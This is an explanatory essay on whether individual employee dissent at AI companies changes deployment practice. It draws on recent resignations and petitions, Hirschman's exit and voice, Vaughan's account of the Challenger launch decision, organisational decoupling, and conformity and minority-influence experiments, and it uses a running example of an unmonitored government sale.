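# Does individual employee dissent change how organisations deploy AI?

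## What counts as dissent and what counts as change

Employee dissent at AI companies means staff objecting to how their employer builds, sells or uses AI. It ranges from emailing a manager with a concern to publishing a resignation letter in a newspaper. Since 2018 it has featured in several of the industry's best-known disputes, many of them over military, police or immigration customers, and it continued through 2026. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported in July that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed one letter. In October several people resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, over its military work, according to NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work'*.

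There are three main views on whether such acts change what the companies do. The first is that one person who knows the system can start a change by pointing out a danger, because colleagues with private doubts then learn that others share them. The second is that any one employee is replaceable, so someone else takes over the work and the product ships at about the same time. The third is that one person matters only with support from the surrounding structure, such as colleagues ready to join in, a review board with the power to stop a launch, or a law. Liz O'Sullivan, who quit the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over military work, leans towards the third view. In Maldonado (2019), *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, she says that tech workers have a lot of power but executives have more, and that legislation and regulation are the best way to bring about change.

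This disagreement is partly about a factual question, which is how soon someone else would do the work. But much of it comes from people using "change" to mean anything from a press statement to a new veto over sales.

### A customer nobody can watch

A company that has trained a capable language model might get an offer from a government agency that wants to run the model on its own closed network. The company would receive no usage logs, so it could not tell whether the agency was summarising reports or choosing targets. Somebody would have to decide whether to sell, and on what terms.

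A company's deployment practice is how it regularly decides whether to release, sell or use an AI system, and on what conditions, so a single sale does not count. If the company regularly accepts a promise of lawful use instead of monitoring, that is its practice, even if it states a different policy on its website.

For such a decision, a salesperson drafts the proposal, a safety engineer tests the model, a lawyer writes the terms and a vice-president signs. This launch review is a routine, which Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a website for researchers, defines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". An incentive is whatever the company rewards or penalises, here the salesperson's bonus and the promotion that follows a big launch. A norm is a shared expectation of what colleagues will accept or disapprove of.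 In this company, nobody at the meeting finds it odd to sell without logs, and the person who asks about them gets a disapproving look.

It is tempting to think of routines as pure inertia. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, argued against that. They separated the ostensive aspect of a routine, the general pattern people have in mind when they say "the launch review", from its performative aspect, the things particular people do on a given day. Each performance can depart a little from the pattern, and a departure that colleagues copy becomes part of the pattern. So a reviewer who starts asking every customer for usage logs, and whose successors keep asking, has changed the launch review without anyone rewriting a policy. This is probably the best footing for the view that one person can start something. (Her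 successors may also drop the question in their first week.)

In a closely similar case, Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, said that Google seems to have no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI and "limited visibility" into the deployment, NDTV reported. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing and entering public-sector contracts. Google's reply was about the review before signing, but Kirsch was complaining about what happens afterwards.

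### Voice, refusal, exit, whistleblowing

Dissent begins when staff and management disagree about whether a harm is real, who may decide on it, or whether the remedy is enough. Most reports of a problem don't reach that point. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, divide the handling of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, management decides how to treat it, and the organisation responds. Often this process works, as when an engineer reports that a filter fails and the team repairs it.

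Voice means objecting from inside an organisation to change a decision. The safety engineer in the example uses voice when she writes to tell the vice-president that the company should not sell without logs. O'Sullivan used it at Clarifai, which was working on a Pentagon drone-surveillance programme. She wrote to the chief executive to ask whether the technology would go into weapons, and asked him to commit to ethical measures.

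Refusal means declining a particular task while staying employed. In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an "air gap", which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts.

Exit means leaving the organisation, quietly or in public protest. O'Sullivan quit Clarifai the day after its chief executive told staff at a meeting that the company would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons.

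Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Former staff can do it as well as current ones. An engineer who shows a regulator that her company skipped its own safety tests is whistleblowing, but telling a newspaper that she dislikes military sales would not count, because it discloses no wrongdoing. A petition for regulation need not disclose any either, so it can be voice with an outside audience rather than whistleblowing.

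People can do most of these things alone or together. Collective action is coordinated action by two or more employees, such as a petition or a strike. Two is a low threshold, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that it matters because workers who act together claim to represent more than one person's view and get part of their power from that claim.

### What management learns from a departure

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of the choice between leaving and complaining. Hirschman began with the customers of a declining firm and extended his analysis to the members of organisations. Dissatisfied people can leave or speak up, and loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes some of them stay long enough to speak up.

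Managers learn different things from exit and voice. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's scheme, describes voice as "rich in information" and exit as a possibly ambiguous signal, because a firm that loses customers may not find out what disgusted them. If the safety engineer quietly takes a job elsewhere, the vice-president may suppose that she wanted more money. If she sends a memo about the missing logs, he knows what she objects to and what would satisfy her. But he can ignore the memo without losing anything himself, whereas her departure hurts the company even if he never learns why she left.

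When people can easily leave, dissent can weaken, because those who leave first are often those who would have complained loudest. Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railways, where the customers who minded bad service most switched to lorries once they had the option. The railway lost its sharpest critics, and because public money kept it running, the lost fares put little pressure on it to improve. Safety staff with offers from other laboratories may be in a similar position. If the five people most troubled by unmonitored sales all leave, the next launch review will face fewer objections than the last.

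Exit should not necessarily be hard, because an employee who plainly cannot leave has little to threaten with. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this relationship as a game in which exit and voice are both costly. Leaders can prevent exit by choosing another policy, and voice gives members a share of the surplus from avoiding it. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the safety team would cost the company $10 million, and that the team would stay if the company insisted on usage logs, at a cost of $4 million in lost sales. Keeping the team then saves $6 million. A team with some bargaining power can claim part of that saving as further restrictions on the sale, while a team without it gets only the logs. If the cost of replacing the team falls to $1 million, the logs are no longer worth the lost sales to the leaders, and they let the team leave. In this model, replaceability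 is a matter of degree, and the cost of replacement varies between employees and from month to month.

Employees face a harder choice between exit and voice than the customers Hirschman described. In his later article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty was present, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. He had come to think that he had underrated voice in some situations, including those where the effort becomes a benefit because some people find taking part worthwhile in itself. For an employee, exit can mean giving up a salary, and voice can end in dismissal. According to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Kirsch wrote that Google staff are scared to speak out because their contracts prohibit public criticism of the company. Google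 says that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. At OpenAI, three fired safety researchers disputed their dismissals in an open letter in October 2026 and said that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on employees, according to Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Dismissals can have this effect whatever the employer's actual reasons, if colleagues come to expect worse consequences for speaking up.

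An employee who resigns publicly also explains why they left. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, left in June 2026 and published his reasons in July. He wrote that he had disagreed with senior managers who insisted Google would not sign a classified Pentagon deal, and that they largely ignored his warnings. Google knows why he left, but he can no longer argue about the next contract from inside the company.

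### Five levels of change

How deep a change goes is a separate matter from whether one happened. The table runs from the shallowest level to the deepest.

| Level of change | In the running example | A reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The chief executive says that the company takes misuse seriously | Microsoft's Satya Nadella answered staff who opposed an immigration-enforcement contract by explaining that it supported email, calendars and documents |
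| Single decision | The company turns this agency down | Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon drone programme |
| Written rule | A policy forbids sales without usage logs | Google ended forced arbitration in sexual misconduct cases after a staff walkout |
| Working routine | The launch review stops any sale that lacks logs, even at the end of a poor quarter | Salesforce created an office to write guidelines and evaluate uses of its technology |
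| Incentives and decision rights | A board outside the sales department can veto the contract, and no one's promotion depends on signing it | DeepMind staff demanded an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects |

The DeepMind entry, from Paul, is a demand that staff made in May 2026. The other entries, from Maldonado, are actions that companies took. The Salesforce case belongs at the level of routine only if the office does in practice what the company set it up to do, and product managers there may or may not work any differently.

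An organisation can easily issue a statement without changing its daily work. This gap between stated policy and daily work is called decoupling. The company in the example might truthfully announce that it reviews every sensitive customer, even if each review takes twenty minutes and none has ever stopped a sale. Google's AI principles include human oversight and alignment with international law, yet some current and former employees told the BBC that they remain concerned about how these commitments work in classified settings, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Their concern is about decoupling, and it is very hard for outsiders to confirm or dismiss because the settings are classified.

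Cancelling a contract loses the company revenue, but it leaves bonuses, launch reviews and informal pressure in meetings unchanged. The company will handle the next agency's request the same way, and the rejected agency may buy from a competitor. A company may also refuse a specific demand but change a broader policy, which a study would miss if it checked only whether the demand was met. In 2020 Microsoft employees asked their leaders to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, the company ignored the demand but banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month.

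Written rules are a deeper form of change, but they may not change what an organisation does. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan discuss the AI principles that Google published in 2018 after months of internal protest. They conclude that principles and formal reviews can improve accountability, but do not solve the problem of independent oversight unless the organisation changes as well. Management can also delete a rule. One of the DeepMind demands of May 2026 was that Google restore its dropped pledge against AI weapons and surveillance tools.

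Individual change depends on particular people, such as a vice-president whom an engineer persuaded or a reviewer who happens to ask about logs. Structural change alters rules, incentives or decision rights and persists when those people are replaced. A rough test is to imagine that the persuaded vice-president retires and a stranger with the same sales targets takes the post. If unmonitored sales resume within the year, the change was individual. Individual change still matters because it may prevent a harmful sale and give others time to write a rule.

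### One author, many signatures

One person's act can rarely be separated from other people's, though the three answers all refer to "one person". Every petition starts with somebody's draft. O'Sullivan wrote her letter for a group and then resigned alone. In 2020 Google removed Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after she submitted a paper criticising a kind of language model important to its search business. Her removal led to several collective actions inside and outside the company.

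The case of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as dissent. Drawing on interviews with her, HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that in 2024 she was troubled by Google's contract with the Israeli government and did not know what to do beyond wearing a protest hoodie to the office. Then a colleague leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with people organising a union. She stayed another year, co-organised a demonstration in February 2026, and in April used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while, which she called a personal sick-out. In October she resigned, with a letter to her colleagues. She had concluded that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

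Anyone who measured the effect of her colleague's departure that week would have seen a private exit that changed nothing. If Liguori's account is right, the departure had its effect through another person over the following year, and it needed an organising effort that already existed. That favours the structural answer, but it doesn't make the colleague dispensable, because Liguori had been thinking of not returning from maternity leave. It is easier to identify who bears the burden of dissent than who deserves credit for its effects. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that the actions may be collective, but the risks of organising them often fall on individuals.

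## Working out what keeps a risky practice going

Before the safety engineer objects to another sale without usage logs, she needs to know why her company keeps making such sales. The vice-president may care more about revenue than about misuse, which is the most obvious explanation. The sale could also go through because the company has made a dozen like it and no longer notices the missing logs, because nobody in the launch review is responsible for asking about them, or because everyone who signs believes somebody else has checked. A frank talk with the vice-president would help in only some of these cases.

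### Normalisation of deviance

Investigators had to choose between explanations of this sort after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had failed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had argued against launching because of the cold.

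The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, reports that managers at NASA, the American space agency, followed every launch decision rule before the Challenger disaster. She also found that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had repeatedly recommended flying with known problems in the boosters. The accepted account, based mainly on the findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, was that managers knew of the danger and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she wanted to study an organisation that had violated rules, and NASA looked like a typical one. She believed the accepted account until she read the original documents in the National Archives.

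Her explanation is the normalisation of deviance. People notice something they did not expect from their design and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and officially record it as acceptable. When it happens again, they no longer count it as a deviation.

At NASA this began when engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings on a returning booster and judged it acceptable, because they thought the joint's second O-ring would hold if the first failed. That judgement became the starting point for the next assessment, and over the following years they accepted more and more risk. Each decision looked minor and correct on its own, and the people making them did not see that the risk they accepted was growing.

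The warnings also came in forms that were easy to explain away. Sometimes engineers traced damage to something as small as a piece of lint, fixed it, and then saw several flights without damage. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three nights of about 20°F came back with the worst damage so far. Engineers suspected the cold but had no data to show it was the cause, and nobody hurried to collect any because Florida seemed unlikely to have such a cold spell again. By the middle of 1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had recently changed a procedure in a way that made erosion more likely, so they took the damage as confirmation that they understood the joint.

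NASA's norms made this reasoning hard to interrupt. Hunches were welcome in the laboratory, but launch decisions required quantitative data. Congress had backed the shuttle on the understanding that frequent flights would largely pay for it. So as long as the data supported flying, engineers could not halt the schedule to find out why the joint behaved as it did. They also had so many procedures to complete that completing them made them feel the shuttle was safe. Vaughan concludes that the staff were conforming to the norms of their workplace rather than deviating from them.

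Part of the record doesn't fit her account neatly. In December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning a part without back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after signs that a primary seal had failed, it placed a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger. So the engineers and managers were still relying on the second O-ring years after NASA had officially stopped counting it as a back-up. That could be recklessness, but normalisation would have produced the same records.

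### The objection that failed

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling heard how cold the launch morning would be and called a meeting of engineers, including Roger Boisjoly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, far below anything they had data for. On a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy project manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and thought the programme's higher levels should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had raised some questions that needed looking into, and later confirmed to the Presidential Commission that he had decided not to escalate the matter.

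The main teleconference that evening linked 34 people at three sites for two hours. Thiokol recommended no launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which also had the worst damage. The engineers had rushed their charts to meet their own deadline, because they wanted a decision before fuelling began. Cancelling after that would mean emptying the tank, which was slow and costly. They had divided the charts between them and never read them together. Some of the data suggested that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and some showed problems at 75°F, on the warmest launch. Boisjoly testified that he had taken one chart unchanged from an earlier presentation, and that it also included the rationale for continuing to fly.

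Marshall's managers attacked the analysis angrily. They would have had to defend it to their own superiors, and a 53°F limit would have applied to every later flight. Thiokol's staff in Utah then left the call to confer. The engineers had no new data to offer, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that one manager had been told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one.

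When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Marshall's managers asked whether anybody had more to say. Nobody spoke up, so people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. While Thiokol was off the line, the top decision-maker at Marshall had been listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch, but the engineers did not know this.

The objection failed largely because the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, using a standard of evidence designed for proving that a launch was safe. Vaughan argues that concern and hunches should have been enough to stop the launch. By the usual standard, the managers' criticism of the engineers' analysis was fair. NASA officials said that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and Vaughan found that all but two of the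 engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. The engineers were also contradicting years of their own assessments in a single evening.

The Presidential Commission concluded instead that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have held the launch if they had. If so, a phone call to someone above Reinartz might have saved the crew, though on Vaughan's account the caller would have met the same demand for numbers. Both could be partly right, because senior officials who had not sat through years of reassurance might have been easier to alarm. The two accounts of the years before the launch are closer than the argument about blame suggests, since the Commission describes managers who failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable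 risk.

Challenger is one case, and Vaughan could study it so closely only because it ended in disaster. It cannot show how often organisations accept an anomaly that turns out to be harmless. What happened afterwards does support her view that replacing people is not enough. NASA repaired the joint, replaced the managers held responsible and tightened its decision rules, but left the schedule pressures and political bargains largely alone. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck the wing, and the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings. (They had asked Vaughan to sit on the investigation board, so their agreement with her is not entirely independent.)

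At the AI company, the first sale without logs may have come with a two-page memo explaining why this agency deserved an exception. By the tenth, the salesperson writes "as before". The company has less evidence to go on than NASA, whose engineers could inspect the boosters that came back. Because the company gets no data from a model on a closed network, it hears no bad news whatever the agency does with the model, and it could easily mistake that for a sign that nothing has gone wrong.

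### Routines as imagined and as performed

Exceptions become ordinary through repeated work, such as a launch review. Feldman and Pentland distinguish between a routine as people picture it and as they perform it, and the waivers at Marshall illustrate the difference well. A launch constraint was supposed to stop launches until someone solved the problem, but at Marshall it led to a waiver and then to a launch. A newcomer in late 1985 would probably have learned the routine as Marshall performed it.

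People can also correct a variation without anyone forbidding it. Thiokol's recommendation not to launch was a variation, because engineers had never made one on the eve of a launch. Everyone on the call followed the usual rules, including hard questioning, quantitative proof and deference to rank. By the end of the evening, Thiokol had made the usual recommendation to launch.

A reviewer at the AI company who starts asking customers for usage logs could meet the same response. The salesperson might complain that she is holding up the deal, and the vice-president might tell her, kindly, that the review is about the model and not the customer. Her question has a better chance if colleagues can see her asking it and can ask it without her. Adding a line to the review form would therefore work better than sending private emails, which would stop when she left, because the next reviewer would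 have to fill in the line or decide to delete it.

Frequent reorganisations reduce the chance of working out what keeps a risky practice going. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One, an intern they call James, had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and reorganisations could break those relationships.

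Feldman and Pentland explain how a variation can spread but not how often this happens, and researchers still disagree about how rigid routines are. Their theory is a reason to try a small change and watch what colleagues do with it, but not to expect the change to last.

### Incentives and decoupling

Colleagues will correct a variation from the usual practice sooner if it costs one of them a bonus. A company can avoid that conflict by adopting a policy without changing the work it rewards. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory of this separation, known as decoupling, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). As Ali and colleagues summarise it, organisations under outside pressure adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy, and their managers then keep the goals vague and do not look closely at the daily work. For example, a school principal may introduce a scheme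 to improve teaching but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

Sometimes staff ignore a policy, as when a company requires usage logs but sells without them. In other cases they follow it, but it makes little difference. For instance, they might review every sale using a form with no question about what the customer does afterwards. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that this faithful but ineffective compliance had become more common, because public demands for transparency make it look immoral for a company to ignore its own policy. They expected to find it where results are hard to measure, and Ali and colleagues think AI ethics fits that description well. Ineffective compliance is also harder to expose than an ignored policy, since anyone who checks whether staff followed the policy will find that they did.

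Interviewees described product teams as mostly friendly to the ethics staff, who lacked the authority to require anything. Leaders set the launch dates, and teams often came for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would have meant missing the date. Promotions depended on launches and on company-wide measures such as revenue or monthly users. James's job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring harmful activity on its platform than by slowing it down, but he never saw proof that strong. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem, because work goes ahead unless the objector can produce numbers that nobody has collected.

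Some staff found ways round this. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Whether such tactics worked depended on who was in the team. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. A small minority described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee to approve sensitive uses, and mostly supported them.

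Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may miss the most tightly controlled workplaces. The fieldwork also dates from around 2022, before the boom in chatbots, so it is evidence about how the industry worked then.

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues examined software engineers' ethical concerns and what the engineers felt able to do about them. The engineers regarded product managers, who set a product's priorities and timetable, as the decision-makers they had to convince before certain ethical measures could go ahead. This summary comes from *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), in which Smith, Luka and colleagues put similar questions to product managers.

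Researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries, all of whom used generative AI at work. In the survey, 77 per cent said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use looks like, and 37 per cent reported a lack of incentives. One interviewee, Jae, said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". About 80 per cent of survey respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, ranging from protecting data privacy, the most common at 47 per cent, to adversarial testing, in which staff attack a system on purpose to find its faults, the least common at 14 per cent.

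Smith and colleagues then estimated how each practice varied with conditions at the respondent's workplace, allowing for firm size and industry. Having a policy on generative AI multiplied the odds of adversarial testing by 14.44. The paper describes this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but odds and probabilities differ. Suppose that 5 in 100 people without a policy do such testing. Their odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 14.44 gives a probability of about 43 per cent, which is less than nine times as likely. That is still a large difference. But the same people reported both the policy and the practice at the same time, so a company may simply have introduced the two together, as the authors acknowledge. (Google funded the research.)

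The survey is more useful for showing what one person can do alone. Reading a supplier's data terms, asking about a model's limitations and documenting the model take far less money, staff and approval than audits, bias tests and adversarial testing. Adoption of most practices was higher where incentives were clear, but the link was not statistically significant for privacy or transparency measures. The authors infer that individuals can adopt these without being rewarded. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the estimated odds of adoption were still about 1.55 times higher with clear incentives, and a survey of 303 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

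Small practices sometimes become compulsory. One product manager described a company tool in which staff record each data request and its licence terms, and the approval number then goes into the product's record. Even colleagues who never heard the original argument for checking licences have to check them.

### The problem of many hands

No one person made the whole decision to launch Challenger. NASA's readiness review had four levels, starting with contractors, who certified their own parts in writing, and ending with a conference led by a senior official, Jesse Moore. Everyone carried out the steps, but the O-ring problem appeared nowhere in the several inches of paperwork they produced. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol. Mulloy waived the launch constraint, and Moore did not know it existed. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, said the "reporting chain" did not require him to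 pass on the engineers' concerns, the Los Angeles Times reported. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, learned only at the launch that Reinartz had not reported those concerns to other NASA officials, according to the Online Ethics Center.

When many people each contribute part of a decision, those with the power to stop it may not know what those who want to stop it know. This is called the problem of many hands. It describes how organisations work and doesn't settle how much blame each person deserves.

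People at each level of an AI company tend to see ethical decisions as the job of the level above. Engineers think product managers decide on ethical questions. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought more senior managers decided, and saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold existing standards. Some assumed other teams had already dealt with the ethical questions. One of them, Peter, said he trusted his colleagues to have approved a tool as responsible before it reached him. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back her team in delaying someone else's launch.

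These results are people's descriptions of their own power, and product managers have reason to understate theirs. Smith and colleagues warn against reading the results as an excuse for product teams to do less. Checking who has stopped launches in the past is a safer way to find out who has the power to do so.

The sale without logs could happen in the same way. The salesperson assumes that the safety engineer will object if there is a problem. The engineer tests the model, as the review requires, and passes it. The lawyer confirms that the contract requires lawful use. The vice-president sees three approvals and signs, though none of the four has decided that the company can do without logs.

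### Diagnosing the unlogged sale

| Cause | Sign that it is at work | What one employee could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Justifications get shorter as exceptions get larger, and staff cite past sales as proof of safety | A dated list of exceptions, and agreement before the next sale on what would stop it |
| Routine | Nobody remembers choosing the steps, and a new question disappears when the person asking it moves | A question on the review form that colleagues can ask without her |
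| Incentives and decoupling | Exceptions cluster at the end of the quarter, or every sale passes a review that has never stopped one | Documentation and questions about use, but rarely bonuses or veto rights |
| Many hands | Each person who signed names someone else as the one who checked | The facts, taken to whoever can stop the sale, and a named owner for the question of logs |

Suppose the safety engineer looks up her company's last ten sales to agencies. Seven went through without logs, and the written reasons shrank from two pages to a phrase. A former reviewer used to ask for logs, but her successor did not know that. Five of the seven sales closed in the last week of a quarter. When the engineer asks who approved the missing logs, she gets three different names.

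All four causes are present, which is probably normal, and she cannot work on all of them. She can most easily find out whether the vice-president knew, by showing him the list and asking whether he would have signed the last sale if he had seen it first. If he is surprised and stops the next one, the main obstacle was missing information, and she should get the question about logs added to the form before he changes jobs. If he knew and signed because the quarter was ending, a better memo will not change the next sale, and she will need colleagues to join her or a rule that he cannot waive.

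## Speaking up: when one objector moves colleagues and managers

The safety engineer has her list of ten sales, and the next launch review is on Thursday. She expects the salesperson, the lawyer and the vice-president to approve another sale without usage logs. She suspects that two product managers who will also attend dislike these sales, but neither has ever said so. If she objects, they may back her or stay silent, and the vice-president may approve the sale either way.

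### One ally in the room

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described an experiment on people who disagree with everyone else in a room. He put one unsuspecting student in a group of seven to nine young men, where all the others were his accomplices. The experimenter showed them a line and asked each man in turn to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. The accomplices all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

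People who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 students whom Asch tested went along with the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did so nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had quickly decided that they must be wrong. Others had suspected that the majority were following the first speaker like sheep, but gave the same answer anyway.

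Asch then gave the student a partner who answered correctly, and errors fell by three quarters, to roughly 9 per cent. Errors also fell to 9 per cent when the partner chose a line that was further off than the majority's. So if the engineer asks for too much on Thursday, such as an end to all sales to agencies, a product manager who only wants logs may still find it easier to ask for them. The size of the majority mattered less than its unanimity. Students gave in 13.6 per cent of the time against two opponents and 31.8 per cent against three, but majorities of up to 15 added little more.

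An ally can also do damage by giving up. In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent. He then joined the majority, and the students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. An objector who leaves the company may therefore discourage her colleagues less than one whom the vice-president persuades in front of them, though an experiment lasting minutes is weak evidence about a resignation.

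The students liked their partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they answered independently. Colleagues emboldened by an objector may sincerely deny that she was the reason they spoke up, so interviewing them later could understate her effect.

Asch's subjects were male American students with nothing at stake. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent on the line task. When they paid for correct answers, it fell to 25 per cent, the same as the average they cite from an analysis of 44 close repetitions of Asch's experiment. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38 per cent conformed. They also describe an experiment with 90 participants in which rewards reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult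 one. Judging whether an unmonitored sale is dangerous is difficult, so raising the stakes may not make people in a launch review think more independently.

### Saying the same thing every time

In Asch's experiments, a partner who gave the right answer helped people say what they could already see. But the lawyer and the salesperson see nothing wrong with the sale, so the engineer has to change their minds.

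In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues tested whether a minority could sway a majority. According to *Minority Influence* by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), the researchers showed blue slides of varying brightness to groups of six, two of whom were accomplices. When the accomplices called every slide green, the four real participants answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time. When the accomplices called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.25 per cent. In a control group without accomplices, it was 0.25 per cent. According to tutor2u's *Minority Influence* (2021), the participants were 172 women and there were 36 slides, so those who heard the consistent pair gave an average of about three "green" answers each.

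That is a small effect, and the accomplices were wrong about the slides. But when each participant later judged a series of colours from blue to green in private, those who had heard the consistent pair started calling the colours green earlier than the control group did. In a 1976 follow-up, Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage compared a consistent pair with a consistent majority of four accomplices facing two participants. Participants publicly answered "green" 40.16 per cent of the time with the majority and 10.07 per cent with the minority, but only the minority changed participants' private judgements. Moscovici concluded that people comply with a majority without thinking much about the question, but reconsider it when a minority will not give way. Other psychologists have disputed whether the two processes are so different.

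If he was right, the engineer should ask for logs at every review and give the same reason each time. She should not expect anyone to agree openly, but months later the lawyer might start asking about logs on other deals without remembering where he got the idea.

Consistency can also look like stubbornness. In a 1974 study, accomplices who followed a visible rule, such as saying "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, had more influence than accomplices who said "green" every time. Gabriel Mugny, one of Butera's co-authors, argued that a minority faces two audiences, the people who set the rules and the people who live under them. In his experiments, participants read texts by minority groups such as ecologists and antimilitarists. The texts took equally firm positions, but some were "absolutely" in favour on every theme and others only "rather" in favour on some. Readers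 generally moved further towards the milder texts, at least openly. For the engineer, this would mean holding firm with the vice-president about logs, while letting the product managers agree with her about this sale without sharing her opinion of military AI.

### A committed quarter

Winning over two product managers is easier than changing what a whole company finds normal. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a committed minority must be to change a group's convention. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both partners typed a name for the face at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's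 choice, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

The researchers then added accomplices who always typed a different name. In five groups the accomplices made up less than 25 per cent, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, where accomplices made up between 25 and 31 per cent, a majority adopted the new name every time. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had one more member than the unsuccessful one.

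The experiment doesn't show that a few more people joining the cause could be enough to remove sexism from office culture, a view Research Live's *Tip the balance* attributes to Damon Centola. Its players had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners, whereas the salesperson's bonus depends on the sale. Nobody in the groups ranked above anyone else, and nobody could dismiss the accomplices, who never tired or changed their minds. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. They expect an only slightly larger minority to succeed where people are attached to the old convention, but they base this on a mathematical model and did not test it on people.

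If roughly a quarter did hold at work, the engineer would need one ally in a launch review of eight people, and a thousand committed colleagues in a company of 4,000. She has a far better chance of changing what people in that review expect of one another than of changing the company's culture.

### One threshold out of a hundred

The extra person in Centola's experiment may not have decided the result, because the two groups also contained different players. But one person can decide such a result in principle, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning applies equally to a petition against unmonitored sales. An engineer with savings and other job offers might have a threshold of zero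 and sign first. A colleague whose visa depends on the job might wait for 80 names.

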